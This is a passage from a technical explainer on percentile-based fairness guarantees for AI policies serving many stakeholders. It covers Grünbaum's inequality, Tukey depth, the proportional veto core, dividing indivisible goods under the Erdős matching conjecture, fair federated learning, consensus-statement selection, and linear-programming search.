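- Extend the sides of that cone to the right of the cut until they enclose as much volume as the original right side. The original fits inside the extended sides, so the new right side is shorter.

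Both changes move volume to the left. The result is a single cone whose center of mass is at the cut or to the left of it. The part of this cone to the left of its own center of mass is (d/(d + 1))^d of the total, and the part to the left of the cut is at least as large. Since the reshaping didn't change how much volume lies to the left of the cut, the same is true of the original polytope. (The precise statement of "bulging outward" is the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, from which Alamdari and colleagues also derive the single peak in the density of returns.)

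Applying the inequality to someone with the opposite preferences also gives an upper limit. No stakeholder ranks x̄ above percentile 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which is always below 63.2%. A system that follows x̄ therefore gives everyone an outcome between roughly their 37th and 63rd percentiles, whatever they want.

The guarantee from Grünbaum's inequality depends on uniform counting. If we draw the two success probabilities in the two-step task independently, the inequality no longer applies, but Helly's theorem still guarantees a floor of one third.

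### Three people and three actions

With Dov, Gwen and Jonas, the bound is exact. Every lottery gives some action a probability p of at least 1/3, and the person who dislikes that action is at percentile (1 − p)², so no lottery can put all three people above 4/9. An even split between the three actions puts each person at exactly 4/9, or 44.4%. Adding more people can't lower the floor, because the even split is x̄, which anyone would rank at 44.4% or higher.

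If Ana, Ben and Cleo each like a different action instead, any lottery gives at least one of those actions a probability p of 1/3 or less. The person who likes that action is then at percentile 1 − (1 − p)² at most, which is no higher than 5/9. Giving each action a probability of 1/3 puts all three people at 5/9, or about 55.6%, so again no lottery can guarantee everyone more.

The example that Alamdari and colleagues use in their November 2024 preprint to show that their bound is tight doesn't attain it. The example uses people of the second kind, who each like one action. The proof uses the share of lotteries that are at least as good for a person as the even split, which is 4/9 of the triangle when there are three actions. But their definition is based on the share that are no better than the even split, which is 5/9. The theorem is correct as stated, and the example does attain the bound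 if the rewards are reversed so that each person dislikes one action.

The same comparison works for any number of people who each single out a different action:

| Number of people and actions | Floor from counting or Helly's theorem | Highest floor if each dislikes one action | Highest floor if each likes one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
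| 100 | 1% | 37.0% | 63.0% |

With an even split over 100 actions, someone who dislikes only one action avoids it 99% of the time but is only at the 37th percentile. Someone who likes only one action gets it 1% of the time and is at the 63rd percentile.

The guaranteed floor can also be raised slightly. Alamdari and colleagues calculate it from the number of state-action pairs, which overstates the polytope's dimension when there is more than one state. With discounting, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For two states and two actions, using this bound raises the guarantee from 42.2% to 44.4%. In a large system the difference is negligible because both figures are close to 1/e.

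### Tukey depth and the 64% rule

The lowest percentile that a policy could have in any linear ranking is its Tukey depth, a measure John Tukey proposed in the 1970s. The depth of a point is the smallest share of a distribution that lies on one side of a flat cut through that point, counting points on the cut. A deepest point generalizes the median to several dimensions. When the points are policies, each cut corresponds to a possible stakeholder, so a policy's depth is the floor the developer can promise people without knowing their preferences.

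In the triangle, the even split between all three actions has a depth of 4/9, the most any lottery can have. An even split between A and B has a depth of zero, because someone who wants only C finds it as bad as anything the system could do. But it is the fairest choice if Ana and Ben are the only stakeholders, since it puts both at their 75th percentiles. A developer who knows who the stakeholders are can therefore promise them more than the depth, but that promise won't cover newcomers.

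Some polytopes allow a higher floor than a triangle does. In the system with two actions in each of 300 equally visited states, the polytope is a 300-dimensional cube. Every flat cut through the center of a cube divides it in half, so tossing a coin to choose the action in each state puts everyone at exactly their 50th percentile. The general formula guarantees only about 37% in 300 dimensions. The floor cannot be higher than 50% if two people have opposite preferences.

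*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) applies the same geometry to voting. When voters disagree about two or more issues, a majority will often support replacing any given proposal with another, and these replacements can form a cycle. Suppose that voters' favorite positions are spread uniformly over a convex region, that each voter prefers whichever proposal is closer to their favorite, and that the current policy is the average of all the favorites. The voters who prefer a rival proposal are all on the rival's side of a flat boundary halfway between it and the current policy. The average lies on the other side, so by Grünbaum's inequality the rival gets less than 63.2% of the vote. If a change requires a 64% majority, no proposal can defeat the average position. The result also covers some non-uniform distributions.

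In Caplin and Nalebuff's model, people are points and each rival proposal makes a cut that divides them. Quantile fairness swaps these roles, so that each person makes a cut through a set of policies. Caplin and Nalebuff therefore have to assume that voters' opinions are spread out in a regular way, which may not be true of a real electorate. The 1/e floor holds however people's preferences are distributed, because the developer decides how to count the policies.

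### Why the real floor is often much higher

The 1/e bound is a worst case, and small changes to the example can move people far above it. If Dov, Gwen and Jonas have a fourth action that none of them dislikes, the system can always take it, which puts all three at the 100th percentile. Adding actions that none of them wants also helps Ana, Ben and Cleo. With L actions in total, splitting the time evenly between their three favorites puts each of them at percentile 1 − (2/3)^(L−1), which is 55.6% for three actions, 80.2% for five and 98.3% for eleven. Alamdari and colleagues point out that x̄ may therefore be a very poor choice, since there might be a policy that everyone ranks at 99%, as there is in their warehouse simulation.

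Some policy gives everyone a higher return than x̄ unless a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, is the same for every policy. This is because x̄ is in the interior of the polytope, so the system can adjust it a little in any direction, and if no such sum exists, some direction raises everyone's return. Dov, Gwen and Jonas can't all do better than x̄ because their returns always add up to 2.

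An exact balance of this kind is unlikely when there are fewer people than dimensions, and inferred rewards will almost never have it. It is common when there are many people and few actions. The test doesn't measure how large the improvement would be. Finding that out requires computing the highest floor for those particular people.

Even the most x̄ can provide may be worth little. In the 20-step task, x̄ rarely succeeds, yet it is at the 62nd percentile for someone who cares only about success.

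### Goods that can't be split

In the polytope, the system can always mix two policies by dividing its time between them or choosing one at random. If it must instead hand out whole items, such as machines or appointment slots, and people judge the result by the items they get, there may be no intermediate option between two allocations.

Babichenko and colleagues allow a person's value for a bundle to depend on its items in any way, as long as adding an item never lowers that value. They compare bundles with a random one that includes each item with probability 1/n, where n is the number of people.

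Suppose n − 1 of the items are valuable and the rest are worthless. At least one person gets no valuable item, and a random bundle would also have missed all of them with probability

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

This is that person's percentile, so no higher floor is safe. The number is the same when n people each dislike one of n actions. With three people and two valuable items, whoever goes without has a percentile of 4/9. As the number of people grows, the highest safe floor falls toward 1/e.

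Counting vetoes guarantees a floor of 1/n. For two people this is 50%, which equals the upper limit of (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), but for larger groups it is below that limit. Babichenko and colleagues used a computer to search for counterexamples among all possible preferences, with up to nine items for three people and up to eight for four or five people. In every case the highest safe floor was exactly (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), and they tentatively conjecture that this holds in general.

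### The matching conjecture

The proof that some fixed floor works for any number of people relies on the Erdős matching conjecture, an open problem about families of sets. The conjecture concerns how many bundles of a given size can satisfy people without making it possible to satisfy n people at once.

Suppose three people are dividing nine items, and each needs a satisfactory pair. There are 36 possible pairs. If a pair is satisfactory when it contains at least one of two special items, 15 pairs are satisfactory, but at most two people can have one. If a pair is satisfactory when both its items come from a fixed set of five, ten pairs are satisfactory, but three people would need six items from that set. In 1965, Paul Erdős conjectured that, for bundles of any size, one of these two constructions always has the most satisfactory bundles possible without there being enough for everyone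 to get one. If so, 16 satisfactory pairs would be enough for three people in this example.

Erdős's version assumes that the same bundles satisfy everyone. In the "rainbow" version, each person has their own list of satisfactory bundles, and the conjecture sets the same threshold for the shortest list. Akiyama and Frankl proved the rainbow version for pairs (see Lu, Ma and Peng, 2026, *Rainbow Matchings in K_{r+1}-free Graphs*). If each of the three people is satisfied with at least 16 of the 36 pairs, they can all have a satisfactory pair, even if their tastes have nothing in common.

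Babichenko and colleagues connect this to percentiles by calling a bundle satisfactory if it meets a person's floor. Suppose no allocation satisfies everyone. The argument then goes as follows:

- There can't be n non-overlapping bundles of k items that satisfy one person each. If the rainbow conjecture is true, someone's list of satisfactory k-item bundles must be short. With k just below the average number of items per person, that person rejects at least 1/e of the k-item bundles.
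- Removing items from a bundle never makes it satisfactory. A theorem by Kruskal and Katona then implies that the person also rejects at least 1/e of the bundles of every smaller size.
- A random bundle has k items or fewer about half the time. The person therefore rejects a random bundle with probability of at least about 1/(2e), or 18.4%.

With a floor below 1/(2e), about 18.4%, they would have rejected fewer bundles than that, which is a contradiction. So if the conjecture is true, everyone can be promised any floor below 1/(2e), and a limiting argument extends this to 1/(2e) itself.

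The factor of two comes from the last step, and Babichenko and colleagues show that no method that gives everyone roughly the same number of items can avoid it. Suppose n people share n − 1 valuable items and a huge number of trinkets. Someone gets no valuable item and roughly an average number of trinkets. A random bundle would be no better than theirs only if it also had no valuable items, which has a probability near 1/e, and had no more than an average number of trinkets, which has a probability near 1/2. That puts the person near the 1/(2e) level, whereas giving them all the trinkets would raise them to the 1/e level.

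In May 2026, Jain and colleagues removed the factor of two. They add many worthless dummy items and run the argument with random bundles that are slightly smaller than usual. Such a bundle almost always has k items or fewer, so the last step no longer loses half the probability. If the rainbow conjecture is true, a floor of 1/e is therefore possible for any number of people, which matches the upper limit. The method gives everyone the same number of items only if the dummies are counted, so one person may get far more real items than another.

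*A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings* (Chi, Sun and Wang, October 2026) proves the ordinary conjecture for every fixed bundle size of three or more, provided that the number of non-overlapping bundles is large enough. When dividing goods, this corresponds to many people with small bundles. The percentile result instead needs a fixed number of people and bundles that grow without limit as dummy items are added. It also needs the rainbow version, because people have different tastes. For bundles of five or more items, even the ordinary conjecture remains open in general.

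Lu and colleagues, writing in late November 2026, still describe the rainbow version as a conjecture. The proved cases they list include pairs, triples when there are enough items, and larger bundles when there are sufficiently more items than needed. The 1/e floor for indivisible goods therefore remains conditional on the conjecture, unlike the 1/e floor for policies in the occupancy polytope.

### Floors that don't depend on the conjecture

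An unconditional guarantee is possible if people's preferences are restricted. If people care only about the best item they receive, they can take turns picking. When the third person picks, at most two better items are gone, and a random bundle would contain neither of them with probability (1 − 1/n)². In general, the person who picks in position i is at percentile (1 − 1/n)^(i−1) or higher, so everyone reaches the highest possible floor, (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

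Taking turns also works when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. The first person to pick gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation, which is the average value of a random bundle. But an average bundle isn't necessarily at the median, because the distribution is very lopsided when a few items hold most of the value. Babichenko and colleagues rely on an inequality that guarantees only a 14% chance, multiplied by 1 − 1/n, that a random bundle is worth the average or less. Those who pick later may also miss items taken before their first turn, which multiplies the guarantee by a factor that can be as low as 1/e. The resulting floor is about 0.14/e, or 5.2%.

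A sharp bound proved in *On Samuels' Conjecture* (2026) raises that figure. It limits how often a sum of independent nonnegative quantities can greatly exceed its average, and it implies Uriel Feige's conjecture that the 0.14 in the inequality can be replaced with 1/e. Substituting 1/e into the argument about taking turns gives a floor of about 1/e², or 13.5%. This floor no longer depends on an unproved conjecture, but it is still well below the 36.8% upper limit.

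For unrestricted preferences, Jain and colleagues obtain an unconditional guarantee by comparing people's bundles with smaller random ones. Each item has a probability of c/n of being in the comparison bundle, where c is at most 1. They prove that for some fixed c, everyone can have a bundle at least as good as a share e^(−c) of these "thinned" bundles, and that no larger share is always possible. Their example is a group of clinics awaiting medical kits. Each kit arrives on time with probability c, and a lottery assigns the kits that do. If the guarantee held for c ≈ 0.7, every clinic could have at least the median result of that process.

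The values of c in the proof are much smaller, at 1/250 for any number of people and about 1/52 for ten. Suppose ten people divide 1,000 identical items. An equal division gives each person 100, and a floor at the 1/e level of the original comparison would require 97. With c = 1/52, each person's bundle must be at least as good as 98% of the comparison bundles, but those contain about two items on average, so five items are enough.

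Progress on the rainbow conjecture would directly improve these constants. For groups of more than ten million people, Jain and colleagues can use any c below about 1/8. Lu and colleagues cite a newer result that might raise this limit to almost 1/2 for large groups, if the number of people it requires doesn't depend on the size of the bundles.

Jain and colleagues compare their guarantee with Feige's residual maximin share, the only other nontrivial guarantee known to work for all such preferences. If some people leave with bundles each worth less than this share, the remaining people can always divide what is left into bundles each worth at least the share. The share is the highest amount for which this holds. With 1,000 identical items and ten people, it is 100 items, far better than five.

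But suppose a person needs at least one red item and one blue item, and there are many of each. Someone else could take all the red items, which are worth nothing to this person on their own, and the remaining items would then be worthless too. The residual maximin share is therefore zero. A random bundle would probably include both colors, even after thinning, so the thinned guarantee requires giving the person at least one item of each color.

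### Chores

Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't help with chores, which are indivisible tasks that nobody wants. Babichenko and colleagues consider a single chore that someone in a group of n must do. Each person gets the chore in only 1/n of the random allocations, so whoever does it is at percentile 1/n. The counting argument guarantees everyone at least that percentile, so 1/n is the highest safe floor, and it shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

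The floor is higher if people can share the chore by taking turns or drawing lots, and each person ranks every way of sharing it. With three people, the problem is then the same as for Dov, Gwen and Jonas, with each action assigning the chore to a different person. Giving each person an equal chance of doing it puts all three at the 44th percentile, instead of leaving one at the 33rd. With 100 people, the floor rises from 1% to 37%.

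## Protecting groups as well as individuals

When everyone has the same percentile floor, the number of people who want the same thing makes no difference. Suppose fifty people want only A, as Ana does, and one person dislikes only A, as Dov does. The max-quantile rule gives A a probability of 29.3%, the same as for one Ana and one Dov, because adding people with identical preferences doesn't change the lowest percentile.

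In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto principle, which lets any group that makes up x% of the people reject roughly x% of the options. The options that no group can reject form the proportional veto core. Moulin built on a procedure that Mueller had studied three years earlier for deciding public spending. In that procedure, each person submits a proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and people take turns striking the option they like least until one remains.

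### Four people and eight options

Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give the exact definition for a finite list. With n people and m options, a group T has a veto power of

v(T) = ⌈m · |T| / n⌉ − 1,

where |T| is the number of people in the group and the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks option c if there is a set B of options such that every member prefers everything in B to c, and m − |B| ≤ v(T). In other words, the group has enough vetoes to strike everything outside B, and all its members would rather have anything in B than c.

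With four people and eight options, each person gets one veto, because with two each they could strike all eight options. Suppose three people rank the options a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h from best to worst, and the fourth ranks them in reverse.

| Group | Vetoes | Options that all members must prefer | Options the group blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three | 1 | 7 | h |
| Two of the three | 3 | 5 | f, g, h |
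| All three | 5 | 3 | d, e, f, g, h |
| The fourth person | 1 | 7 | a |
| The fourth person and any of the others | 3, 5 or 7 | 5, 3 or 1 | None |

The core consists of b and c. Options d and e do best when options are judged by the lowest rank anyone gives them, since nobody ranks either below fifth, but the three like-minded people can block both because they all prefer a, b and c. With only one person on each side, the core would consist of d and e.

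Members of a group have to agree on the set B. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a looser rule, under which each member only has to prefer enough options to c, and those options can differ between members. This can leave no options. If two people rank three options in opposite orders, each can reject their last choice, and together they can reject the middle option because each prefers their first choice to it.

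Under Moulin's definition, at least one option always remains after the vetoes. He also proved that no stricter standard of this kind is possible, as Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) recount in *Computing the proportional veto core*. Any other system that bases veto power only on group size and always leaves at least one option must keep every option that is in the proportional veto core.

The core can be large. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with a fixed number of options and many people who rank them at random, it contains half the options on average. To choose an option from the core, they propose "veto by consumption". Everyone eats their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. In the example, the three like-minded people finish h, g, f, e, d and c in the time it takes the fourth to finish a and b, so b and c disappear last, at the same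 moment, and tie.

### Counting by volume

For policies, Alamdari and colleagues replace the number of options with volume in the occupancy polytope O. A group S blocks policy π if there is a set of policies O′ such that every member of S prefers everything in O′ to π, and

vol(O′) / vol(O) ≥ 1 − |S|/n + ε,

where ε is a small positive number below 1/n. A policy that no group can block is in the ε-proportional veto core. It is enough to check the largest possible O′, which contains all the policies that every member prefers to π.

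The margin ε matters because an infinite list may have no best option. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where option i has a share of 1/2^i and everyone prefers higher numbers. Everyone together can always block the current option in favor of the next. The polytope doesn't have this problem if blocking requires strictly more than 1 − |S|/n of the volume, so we can set ε to zero in small examples.

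Suppose there are three Anas and one Dov, and a lottery picks A with probability p. The Anas all prefer a fraction (1 − p)² of the triangle to this lottery. For the lottery to be in the core, that fraction can't exceed one quarter, so p must be at least 0.5. Dov's percentile is also (1 − p)², and it must be at least one quarter, so p can't be above 0.5. The only lottery in the core therefore picks A exactly half the time. With fifty Anas and one Dov, the only lottery in the core picks A 86% of the time.

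### Cutting the polytope one person at a time

Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core with a sequential algorithm, which they take from work on training shared models:

1. Set each person's share to δ = 1/n − ε/(n + 1) of the original volume.
2. The first person cuts away the policies they like least until they have removed a volume of δ. This sets a minimum on their return.
3. Each of the others in turn does the same to whatever remains, always removing δ of the original volume.
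4. After the last cut, the algorithm picks the remaining policy with the highest total return.

Together, n people remove nδ of the volume, which leaves nε/(n + 1). This is small but never zero.

To see why no group can block the result, suppose group S wants to block a surviving policy π in favor of a set O′. Each member cut from the bottom of their ranking and never reached π, so they can't have cut anything they prefer to π. The members' cuts therefore lie entirely outside O′. The cuts don't overlap, and they have a combined volume of |S| · δ. Adding the volume of O′ gives at least

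|S| · δ + 1 − |S|/n + ε = 1 + ε(1 − |S|/(n + 1)),

which is more than the whole polytope, so no such group exists.

It is also impossible to improve one person's result without hurting someone else. A policy that helped one person and hurt no one would meet every minimum that the cuts set, so it would still be available in step 4. Its total return would be higher, so the algorithm would have picked it instead.

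The order of the cuts can matter a lot. Suppose the only stakeholders are Ana, who wants A, and Ben, who wants B. If Ana goes first, she removes the lotteries that give A less than 29.3%, which is half the triangle. Ben then removes almost everything that remains, keeping only his favorites, which give A 29.3% and B 70.7%. This puts Ana at her 50th percentile and Ben at his 91st. If Ben goes first, their percentiles swap. Going last is an advantage here. When Ben does, Ana has already removed many lotteries heavy in C, which he also dislikes, so he can use his share to remove lotteries that are better for her.

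Ana could get around this by lying. If she claims to value C at 0.99, almost as much as A, her cut removes the lotteries that give B the most. Ben then has to remove the C-heavy lotteries himself, and the result gives A about 70%.

If Ana and Ben cut simultaneously and at the same speed, as in veto by consumption, they end up with an even split. For finite lists, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) note in *k-ApprovalVeto* that an option can win under some order of individual vetoes exactly when it is in the core. A developer who fixes the order is therefore choosing among the outcomes in the core, and should at least draw the order at random.

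The last step of the algorithm also adds up returns, which reintroduces the problem of scale. In a large system, this can matter even if very little volume remains. For example, in 300 dimensions, a copy of the polytope shrunk to 1% of its volume is still 98.5% as wide.

### What one person gets

For a group of one, the definition guarantees a percentile of about 1/n, the same as counting individual vetoes does. With fifty Anas and one Dov, Dov gets no more than that, the 2nd percentile, while the max-quantile rule would put everyone at the 50th. Raising Dov's minimum percentile would require overriding the other fifty people's veto.

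The core is sometimes larger. With fifty Anas and one Ben, it contains every mixture of A and B that gives A between 86% and 99% of the time. A developer who maximizes total normalized return will choose 99%, which leaves Ben at his 2nd percentile. Choosing the policy in the core that makes the worst-off stakeholder's percentile as high as possible gives B 14% of the time and puts Ben at his 26th.

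Large groups get much stronger protection, even if their members don't agree perfectly. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar et al., 2024) proves that if a share α of the people never differ by more than δ′ in the percentile they give a policy, each of them is guaranteed a percentile of at least α − 2ε − 3δ′. For example, if 90% of people agree to within two percentage points and ε is close to zero, they all get at least about their 84th percentile.

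One example from the paper shows how much protecting groups can benefit their members. The available models lie on a line. Nine of ten people want a model at one end, and the tenth wants one at the other end and gets little benefit from any model that isn't very close to it. Rules that equalize utility give everyone 10% of their maximum, although the nine could get 100% without the tenth person. Under the core, each of the nine gets about 90% and the tenth gets about 1%. The max-quantile rule would choose the middle of the line, which lowers the nine to 50% and raises the tenth to only about 6%.

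### Protection by numbers or equal protection

Ianovski and Kondratev discuss 100 people choosing among three options, where 60 rank them a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b, because the 40 can block a and everyone prefers b to c. If the split were 70 to 30, the smaller group could no longer block a, the larger group could block b, and the core would contain only a. If we judged each option by the lowest rank anyone gives it, b would be best in both cases, and even if 99 people preferred a.

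Which result is better depends on the options. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that a president with majority support can govern more easily, and a meeting time that suits most people is better than one that leaves the hall half empty. Protection that grows with a group's size makes sense when people are sharing something like a system's time or attention, where it would be odd for fifty people to get no more than one person. Equal protection is better when the worst outcomes, such as serious harm, are unacceptable for anyone, or when each party can walk away.

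The two approaches also differ in how people can abuse them. Someone who registers fifty fake accounts gains veto power under the core but gains nothing under the max-quantile rule. A single fake account with extreme preferences can substantially shift the max-quantile outcome, but it has little effect on the core in a large population.

Choosing from the core can also conflict with majority rule. In an example from Kondratev and Ianovski with five people and six options, one person blocks an option that the other four rank first or second. The only option in the core is nobody's first or second choice, even though three of the five people rank another option first. A rule that always chooses from the core must therefore sometimes reject an option that a majority ranks first.

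Kizilkaya and Kempe study a compromise in which each person approves their top k options and then casts k vetoes. Each approval cancels one veto. When k equals the number of options, the possible winners are the proportional veto core. With eight options, a group of more than an eighth of the people can then be sure of excluding an option they all rank last. At k = 3, the group has to be more than a third.

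The analysis places people and options in an unknown space where people prefer closer options, and judges the winner by its total distance from everyone. At k = 1, this total is at most three times the minimum possible. With eight options, the limit rises to seven times the minimum at k = 3 and fifteen times for the core. These are worst cases, and the measure assumes that distances are comparable between people.

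If one stakeholder represents a group, the developer can weight that stakeholder by the group's size. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a more general version that weights both people and options. A coalition blocks an option if the coalition's weight exceeds 1 minus the total weight of the options it prefers to that one.

### Training one model for many data owners

In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model without giving each other their data. Earlier methods guaranteed each party a fraction of the best performance it could get from any model, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy. Chaudhury and colleagues give an example with two parties in which every model is useless to at least one of them, so no method can guarantee both parties such a fraction. The proportional veto core still exists in that case because it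 depends only on how each party ranks the models.

The space of all neural networks is too large to divide directly, so the Rank-Core-Fed algorithm works with a sample. It first trains an ordinary shared model by federated averaging. For each party, it then generates variations by moving the model different distances in the direction that most improves that party's results. The variations go into a pool of m models. Each of the n parties in turn removes its m/n − 1 least favorite models, and the algorithm picks whichever of the remaining n models has the highest total utility.

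Chaudhury and colleagues tested this with 10 simulated parties classifying handwritten digits and 100 classifying photographs. They rotated the images by different angles to make the parties' data differ. For each method, they recorded the lowest percentile that any party gave the final model.

| Photographs, 100 parties | Very different data | Similar data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 79% | 88% |
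| CoreFed, an earlier fairness method | 81% | 89% |
| q-FFL, another fairness method | 80% | 91% |
| Rank-Core-Fed | 85% | 95% |

Total utility was about the same for all four methods. The percentiles compare each model only with the pool and the competing methods' models, so 95% doesn't mean the model beats 95% of all possible networks. Rank-Core-Fed chose its model by eliminating low-ranked members of that pool, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The results are far above the 1% that the core guarantees each of 100 parties, but they cover only individual parties and don't show how well the method protects groups.

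### Finding statements that people can agree on

Chooi and colleagues apply the core to texts meant to express common ground. The Habermas machine, a well-known system for this, uses a language model to draft group statements and the Schulze voting rule to choose among them. That rule is majoritarian, so it can override a large minority. Under the core, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it.

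The number of possible statements is practically unlimited, so Chooi and colleagues weight them by a probability distribution, such as the output of a language model. Suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Even a very small minority can then block the insults. The Schulze rule ignores exact duplicates, so if voters consider the neutral summaries interchangeable, a slight majority that prefers an insult can make it win. Counting similar statements separately protects the minority here, but it requires participants to accept the distribution as fair.

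Their algorithm draws a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes the remaining statement that person likes least. The last one left is very likely to be in the ε-core of the full distribution. The required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, a sample of about 30 statements is enough to include one in the core, but the formula in their proof gives a sample size of about 10,800 for identifying it.

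Far fewer were enough in Chooi and colleagues' experiments, which covered six political topics. For each trial, they took 100 personas from a synthetic dataset and had GPT-5 mini write a statement for each one, then rank all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 personas and 20 statements. They scored each winner by its critical ε, the smallest ε at which no group among all 100 personas could block it, so a lower score is better.

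On abortion, the average (lower is better) was 0.0008 for veto by consumption, 0.0075 for the Borda count, which chooses by average rank, and 0.0108 for Schulze. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 for a random statement. A language model was also asked to write new statements, and the test was repeated with only conservative personas.

| Method, on abortion | All personas | Conservative personas |
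|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Language model, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Language model, with 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Language model, with persona descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

A model given only the topic can therefore be badly wrong about a particular group. Chooi and colleagues conclude from the mixed population that a language model's idea of common ground fits the core well, but the evidence is weaker on other topics. Random statements averaged about 0.01 on the other five topics, which left little room for improvement, and on trust in institutions every version of the language model did worse than that. Language models also simulated all the voters, and real people might rank the statements differently.

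Blair and Larson (2026) use a different core, defined over lotteries on statements, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. A group can object to a lottery if switching to another one would leave no member worse off and at least one better off, even if the new lottery ran only for the group's proportional share of the time and they got nothing otherwise. With three Anas and one Ben, this core contains only the lottery that picks A 75% of the time and B 25%, while the proportional veto core allows A anywhere from 50% to 87%. But Blair and Larson's core requires utilities with a meaningful zero, and a lottery can still produce a statement that some people find unacceptable. To choose a single statement, they search for the one that maximizes the lowest utility anyone gets.

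## Computing a policy that meets the floors

The sequential veto algorithm makes one cut per person and stops. The max-quantile rule needs a search, because it raises everyone's floor together until no policy can meet all the floors. Alamdari and colleagues do this search with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best point that satisfies a list of linear conditions. The inputs are each person's reward function, the full table of transition probabilities, and a sample of m policies from the reference distribution.

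1. Calculate every person's return from every sampled policy, and sort each person's returns from lowest to highest. The number in position qm is the estimate of F_i^{-1}(q), the return at percentile q.
2. Set low = 0 and high = 1.
3. Let q be the midpoint of low and high, and look up each person's floor, v_i = F_i^{-1}(q).
4. Ask a linear-programming solver whether any point d in the occupancy polytope satisfies Σ d(s, a) · R_i(s, a) ≥ v_i for every person i.
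5. If so, set low = q. If not, set high = q. Go back to step 3 until the two are less than ε apart.
6. Look up the floors at q = low. Among the points that meet them, have the solver find the one with the highest total return, and convert it into a policy.

Halving the interval works because a person's floor never falls as q rises. Any policy that meets the floors at 60% also meets them at 50%, so if no policy meets them at one level, none meets them at a higher level. Ten tests are enough to find the highest achievable level to within a tenth of a percentage point.

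If everyone had the same minimum return as a floor, the solver could treat that floor as another variable and maximize it in a single step. This doesn't work for percentile floors because F_i^{-1}(q) usually isn't linear in q. Once q is fixed, however, each floor is a constant and the conditions are linear.

Ana wants A and Ben wants B. An exact formula gives each person's return at any percentile, so sampling is unnecessary. To meet a person's floor at percentile q, the system must choose that person's action with probability at least 1 − √(1 − q). A policy can meet both floors if the two minimum probabilities add up to at most 1.

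| Test | q | Minimum probability of A, and of B | Sum | Can a policy meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.293 | 0.586 | Yes |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.646 | 1.293 | No |
| 4 | 81.25% | 0.567 | 1.134 | No |
| 5 | 78.125% | 0.532 | 1.065 | No |

Later tests also fail, at levels closer and closer to 75%. The only policy that passes at 75% chooses A half the time and B the other half.

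### Choosing among the policies that pass

Often many policies pass at the highest level, because the search stops when any part of the group is deadlocked. Suppose half of a system's decisions are between two actions, and Ana and Dov want opposite ones. The other half are among three actions, where Ben wants the first and Cleo wants the second. Ana and Dov can't both be above their 50th percentiles, so the search stops at 50%. At that level, Ben and Cleo each need their preferred action in only 29.3% of the three-action decisions, so the remaining 41.4% can go to any of the three actions.

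If Ben's reward numbers are slightly larger than Cleo's, maximizing the total return puts him at his 91st percentile and leaves Cleo at her 50th. Doubling Cleo's numbers reverses the result. Step 6 therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, as the last step of the veto algorithm does, although nobody can fall below their floor. Rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 makes the choice independent of units, but Ben and Cleo are then tied, and a solver may well return one of the two extremes.

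Step 6 ensures that no other policy is better for one person and at least as good for everyone else, for the same reason as in the veto algorithm. A lexicographic completion also ensures this, using only percentiles. It raises the lowest percentile as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it would hold Ana and Dov at 50% and keep raising the percentiles for Ben and Cleo, who would both reach 75%. Alamdari and colleagues apply this kind of procedure to returns, as one of the rules they compare with theirs.

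To program this method, the developer has to identify who is stuck after each search. For each person, the solver finds the highest return they could get while everyone else keeps their floor. Anyone who can't rise above their own floor stays at it in all later searches. Each search leaves at least one such person, because if each person could rise separately, an average of the policies that raise them would raise everyone together. Ten people therefore need at most ten searches. The drawback is that this method will give up a large gain for someone higher in the order to make a tiny improvement for someone lower.

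### Estimating the return at each percentile

Step 1 is the hardest part in a large system. Alamdari and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is to guess a return v, estimate what share of the polytope's volume gives the person v or less, and adjust the guess by bisection. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan published a method in 1991 that approximates the volume of a convex body in time that grows polynomially with its dimension. But with ten people, ten levels of q and ten guesses for each combination, this approach would require about 1,000 volume estimates.

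The other way is to sample policies uniformly, and the same sample can then be used for every person and every level of q. Uniform sampling is difficult. Picking random points from a box around the polytope and discarding those that fall outside is impractical in high dimensions, because almost all of them do. For lotteries over 11 actions, this could mean drawing ten probabilities independently between 0 and 1 and keeping the draw only if they add up to 1 or less, which happens about once in 3.6 million attempts.

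A random walk avoids this waste. In the hit-and-run version, the program starts at a point inside the polytope and picks a random direction along which the flow conditions still hold. It finds where the line in that direction leaves the polytope on each side, then jumps to a random point between the two ends. After enough jumps, the position is close to uniformly distributed. The number of jumps needed depends on the dimension and on how elongated the polytope is. Neighboring points on the walk resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws.

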